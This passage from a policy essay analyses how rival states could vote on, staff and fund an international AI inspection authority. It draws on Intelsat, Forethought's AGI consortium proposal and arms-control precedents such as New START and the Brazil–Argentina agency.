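These results depend on both countries facing the same number of inspections and halts. If the authority inspected two American sites for every Chinese one, the United States would get 5 − 8 = −3 and would want its veto back. States could prevent this imbalance in inspections by setting equal annual quotas. Equal quotas would not be sensible for halts, because the country with the most dangerous models would face more of them. With three short halts in the United States for every one in China, the United States would get 3 − 6 = −3. Bessent has called the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, so he would presumably assign an even larger loss to a halt.

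A vote also cannot force a state to admit inspectors. If China lost under the override rule and locked the inspectors out anyway, as Iran has done to the IAEA, the authority could only report the refusal. But the rule would still mean that China had to break an agreement in public to block an inspection, instead of just voting against it.

### Four ways to count votes

A real authority would have many members. Suppose it has 50 and can also weight their votes by some measure of their importance in AI. The United States gets 40 percent of the weighted votes, China gets 24 percent, and the other 48 members share the remaining 36 percent equally. Under a double majority, a proposal needs more than half of the states and more than half of the weighted votes. In the last column, a majority of states decides, but the United States and China each have a veto.

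| Proposal | Supporters | States in favor | Weighted votes in favor | One state, one vote | Weighted votes | Double majority | Great-power vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect an American site | China and 30 others | 31 | 46.5% | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Inspect a Chinese site | United States and 30 others | 31 | 62.5% | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Suspend all inspections | United States, China and 20 others | 22 | 79% | fails | passes | fails | fails |

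If each member state had one vote, the others could impose inspections that the United States and China oppose. The United States objected to much less than that when it voted against the members of the UN Panel. Weighted votes would protect American sites but not Chinese ones, so China would have no reason to join. Vetoes would treat the two countries equally, but each would use its veto to block inspections of its own sites.

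In the bottom row, the double majority stops the two great powers from shutting down inspections that most members want. It would not reassure China, because it keeps the American advantage in the weighted count. Giving each rival 32 percent of the weighted vote would remove that advantage. Either could then open an inspection in the other's territory with the support of 25 of the other 48 members.

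Those 48 would decide every contested case, so both rivals would try to get friendly states admitted. China already has 37 partners in WAICO, though they would not all vote with it. The rule for admitting new members would therefore matter about as much as the voting rule.

The formula for the weights would be just as contentious. Weighting votes by computing power would favor the United States, weighting them by population would favor China and India, and weighting them by financial contributions would favor whichever states are willing to pay. States could also limit vetoes to changes in the authority's basic rules, like the American veto at the IMF, and let a double majority decide individual inspections. Each rival could then stop the others from changing those rules, but could not block an inspection of a particular site on its own.

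### What Intelsat did with an American majority

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes an organization whose leading member accepted limits on its own power. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global network of communications satellites. Members invested capital and received financial returns, satellite service and access to the technology.

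A member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, estimated from telephone traffic. The formula counted international calls and also domestic ones over more than 2,000 kilometers, which helped the United States because of places like Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes, and a cap on new members' votes guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent.

The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote by itself. But 14 kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 percent, so the United States needed some European support for those decisions.

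For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed within 60 days. The Europeans could delay such a decision and bargain over it, but they couldn't block it forever if Canada, Japan and Australia all sided with the United States. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The 1964 agreements were temporary, and the United States accepted that it would probably get worse terms later. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share of the votes at 40 percent. The other members had tolerated American control at first partly because they knew it would not last. Europe had considered building a rival system but lacked the technology.

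The United States had a large technical lead and could have built the Intelsat satellite network alone. It wanted partners because a shared system would be a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and because it needed other countries' consent to put ground stations on their territory. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a leading state will share some control with its allies, but much weaker evidence that it will share control with a rival.

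### Intelsat for AGI

In a later proposal, Forethought adapts this design to a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work better and more cheaply than people. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to making advanced chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban training frontier AI outside the project. Forethought explains in its introduction to the series that the design is meant to give other countries real influence over a few decisions while letting the United States run the project day to day.

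Votes would be allocated by equity. The United States would hold 52 percent, and the other founders would together hold 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves, and the project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Releasing a model, deploying it or setting its basic goals would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

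Six of the nine founders would have to agree to a major decision, so any four could block it. The United States could also block it alone, because all the other members together would have only 48 percent of the vote. The founders together would have 67 percent, just enough to clear the two-thirds threshold without any other member.

China could join this American-led project, but not as a founder. Even if it bought every share on sale, it would hold 23 percent, too little to block the founders. Any country that stayed out and kept training frontier models would lose its trade in AI products.

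The equity rule also has a loophole. Companies could buy shares, but only countries could vote. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and those shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and would meet the two-thirds requirement by itself. The founders' separate vote would still restrain it, but a treaty would need to fix each country's share of the votes as well as its equity.

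Forethought's proposal supplements voting with technical and physical safeguards. Half of the data centers would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, who could unlock them only if two-thirds agreed. This works like an approval rule built into the hardware, since a deadlock would leave the models locked. If one leader could use a kill switch alone, New Zealand could stop the project even though it could not win a vote to do so. The United States could still try to seize the data centers on its territory, which is the danger these measures are meant to reduce.

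Intelsat's 60-day rule may be more useful between rivals than its American majority. Suppose the United States and China each have 35 percent of the votes and a third group has 30. If an inspection needs two-thirds, each rival can block it, because the other two have only 65 percent. If the threshold then falls to 60 percent after a week, any two of the three can approve the inspection, so a rival acting alone can only delay it. The delay must be too short for the inspected country to move its chips or delete its records. The states would probably keep the higher threshold for votes to halt training, because otherwise China and the third group could stop American training after waiting a week.

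### Choosing the staff and controlling the evidence

States that cannot agree on a voting rule may still get what they want by choosing the right person to lead the organization. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, call the choice of the next UN Secretary-General critical for AI governance. The next Secretary-General will recommend the UN Panel's next members, and each permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate for the post.

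If both rivals could veto the choice of an AI authority's head, the job would probably go to a cautious diplomat from a third country or stay vacant. The contract should therefore specify who takes over during a vacancy. Otherwise a government that prefers the deputy could block every candidate to keep the deputy in charge. A single long term would make the head less afraid of annoying a government that could otherwise block reappointment, but it would also remove one of the few ways to discipline a bad head.

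Seconded staff, on loan from governments, bring current expertise. But they may also report to their own governments, which did serious damage at UNSCOM. Career staff are more independent, but technical knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, so an authority would have to keep hiring from the few companies it inspects. Teams with both an American and a Chinese member would let each country watch the other, although either member could delay the work by refusing to sign the report.

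Assessed dues would give the whole membership control of the budget, but the largest payers could still cause trouble by paying late. Earmarked money would be worse here than at the WHO. If the United States paid only for inspections in China, the authority would start to look like an American agency even if every finding was correct. Members could allow voluntary contributions but ban donors from choosing which countries or companies the authority inspects.

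The hardest trade-off is over who sees the raw evidence. If the staff publish only their conclusion, a government that dislikes it can say they made it up. If they give all the evidence to every member, members could use the authority to steal model designs. One compromise would let experts from both rivals examine the evidence in a secure room without taking copies. Another would limit inspectors to narrow questions, such as whether a data center has more chips than its owner declared. This would leak less information, but inspectors would also miss more violations.

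### Expiry dates, rival organizations and exit

An expiry date lets states try out an authority without committing to it forever. But it also lets any state with a veto close the authority by blocking its renewal, as Russia did with the joint investigation in Syria. Forethought's draft treaty would instead require permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. States could combine the two ideas by letting the original, narrower mandate continue if members failed to agree on a new one. Then no single state could end inspections by refusing to renegotiate.

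Members will take a state's threat to leave more seriously if it can easily join another organization. The Soviet Union's Intersputnik remained small, so it gave Intelsat's members little alternative. WAICO might be a stronger alternative, because Chinese companies offer powerful models that foreign users can download and run cheaply. China may restrict these downloads, which Chatham House thinks would make the models less appealing. WAICO does not inspect anyone, so at present it competes with an AI authority only for members and attention. If it began certifying models as safe, a developer could choose whichever body had less demanding checks.

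Both rivals would insist on a right to leave. A long notice period, such as a year, would give the other members time to respond, but it would also be long enough to train several new models. Keeping inspections in place until the notice expired would help only if the departing country let the inspectors in. Members could agree in advance to restrict chip sales to a country that left, but the United States controls much of the chip supply and would have little reason to fear this penalty. China would have more reason to fear it, though American export controls already restrict what it can buy. A penalty for leaving would have to hurt both countries, or the one it spared would have much more influence over the staff.

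### Companies as a second master

A company needs more than influence to be a principal of an AI authority. If the authority can test a company's model only with the company's permission, and the company can withdraw that permission, the company holds something very close to a separate contract, because it can punish the authority's staff without asking any government.

Suppose an authority tests ten models a year under voluntary agreements, four of them from one company. If it publishes a harsh report on one of those four, the company may refuse access to the other three. The staff might decide that a private warning would do more good than a public report. They could be right, but their reports would then describe only the risks that companies were willing to have published, and the member states might never learn that anything had been left out.

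Intelsat depended on a company from the start. The American government created COMSAT, a private corporation, to set up the satellite system, and COMSAT managed Intelsat for its first 15 years. Six of COMSAT's 15 directors represented telecommunications companies, six represented the public, and the President appointed the other three. COMSAT had already ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed the agreement. It also represented the United States on Intelsat's governing committee, so the same firm ran the system and cast the largest block of votes on how to run it. The other members didn't get management transferred to Intelsat itself until the permanent agreements.

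Forethought's proposal would contract the development of AGI to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These companies would have leverage even without votes. If a single contractor told the board that a delay would ruin months of work, few board members could judge whether that was true. Hiring several competing contractors would make such claims easier to check, but it would also spread dangerous knowledge more widely.

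Companies can also influence the states that instruct an authority, so its staff could resist every company and still receive instructions that a company had helped to write. Bloomberg reported in Business Standard that Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an outsized role in shaping the White House's approach to China and AI policy.

Requiring AI companies to give the authority access would reduce its dependence on them more than any ethics rule could. National governments would have to impose this requirement, because they can fine a company or take away its license. The authority would also need some of its own engineers and computers to repeat companies' tests. Barring staff from taking jobs at inspected companies for a year or two after they leave would help, but would make it harder to recruit people who could earn far more elsewhere.

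### Would rivals want an inspector at all?

One view is that rival great powers will accept only a weak secretariat, which organizes meetings and collects whatever governments choose to send. Hawkins and colleagues expect states with conflicting aims to delegate less. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen and the narrowing of the UN Panel's mandate both fit this view. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (*AI Safety*, 2026) expected little agreement even from direct talks in September. Gewirtz and Sheehan (*How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, 2026) thought neither country was ready to slow down, but saw plenty for the two to discuss.

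The Chemical Weapons Convention fits this view poorly. The United States, Russia and China all accepted surprise inspections that none of them could block alone. But no member requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so states may have accepted them easily because nobody expected to use them. The pessimists would gain support if negotiators dropped inspections from a draft AI agreement or required the inspected country's consent each time. A draft that let inspectors into even one kind of American and Chinese site without such consent would be strong evidence against the pessimists' view.

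The opposite view is that distrust makes a neutral inspector more valuable. In the earlier example, an inspection by the authority gave one rival 5 units of benefit and did the other 4 units of harm. Suppose each government trusts its own inspectors more, so that a direct inspection is worth 6, but letting in the rival's engineers does 7 units of harm. If each country is inspected once, both end up with −1 under direct inspection and +1 under the authority. A neutral inspector is more useful the more secrets a site contains.

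This argument fails if the rivals also distrust the inspector. If each suspected the authority's staff of favoring the other, and valued the staff's findings at only 3, both would again end up with −1. Iran's complaints about the IAEA show how quickly such distrust can develop once the inspected country believes its enemies are using the reports. If Washington and Beijing both asked a third party such as Singapore to examine the records after a disputed incident, that would be good evidence in favor of a neutral inspector. Their willingness to accept its conclusions would be even better evidence.

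Where a site contains few secrets, the two powers may do better to inspect each other. In a declared data center, for example, each side might lose 2 units if its rival counted the chips and 1 if a neutral inspector did. Each country would then end up with 4 units under either method, but using a neutral inspector would also mean paying an international staff and risking agency slack.

Rival states that want to keep control of an AI authority have a model in nuclear arms control. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that replaced the original START, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The equal quota meant that neither side had to accept more inspections than the other, and no secretariat had to decide whether either had cheated. But the inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.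 There was no international body to keep even part of the system going.

In 1991, Brazil and Argentina created a joint nuclear agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. The IAEA also inspects both countries. Each government therefore gets its own experts' view of the other's sites, and outsiders do not have to rely on the two governments' word. However, this example may make the design look more effective than it is, because relations between the two countries had already improved a great deal before they set up the agency.

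A purely bilateral system for AI would also miss activity in other countries. According to Business Standard, the United States announced new licensing rules in November 2026 for advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Chinese companies could rent computing power there. American and Chinese inspectors could not verify a limit on training in those countries without the host governments' consent. Bilateral verification is therefore better as a first step than as a full replacement for an authority. It would suit counting chips at large American and Chinese sites, but the two powers have more reason to want a common inspector for sites in other countries and for disputes over what a model can do.

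The incident channel offers an early test of whether the two governments can manage without an agent. If they use it to report real accidents, and then let each other's experts visit a data center, the case for doing without one will look much stronger. If each rejects the other's account of the first serious incident, they will have a reason to look for an inspector that both can believe. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
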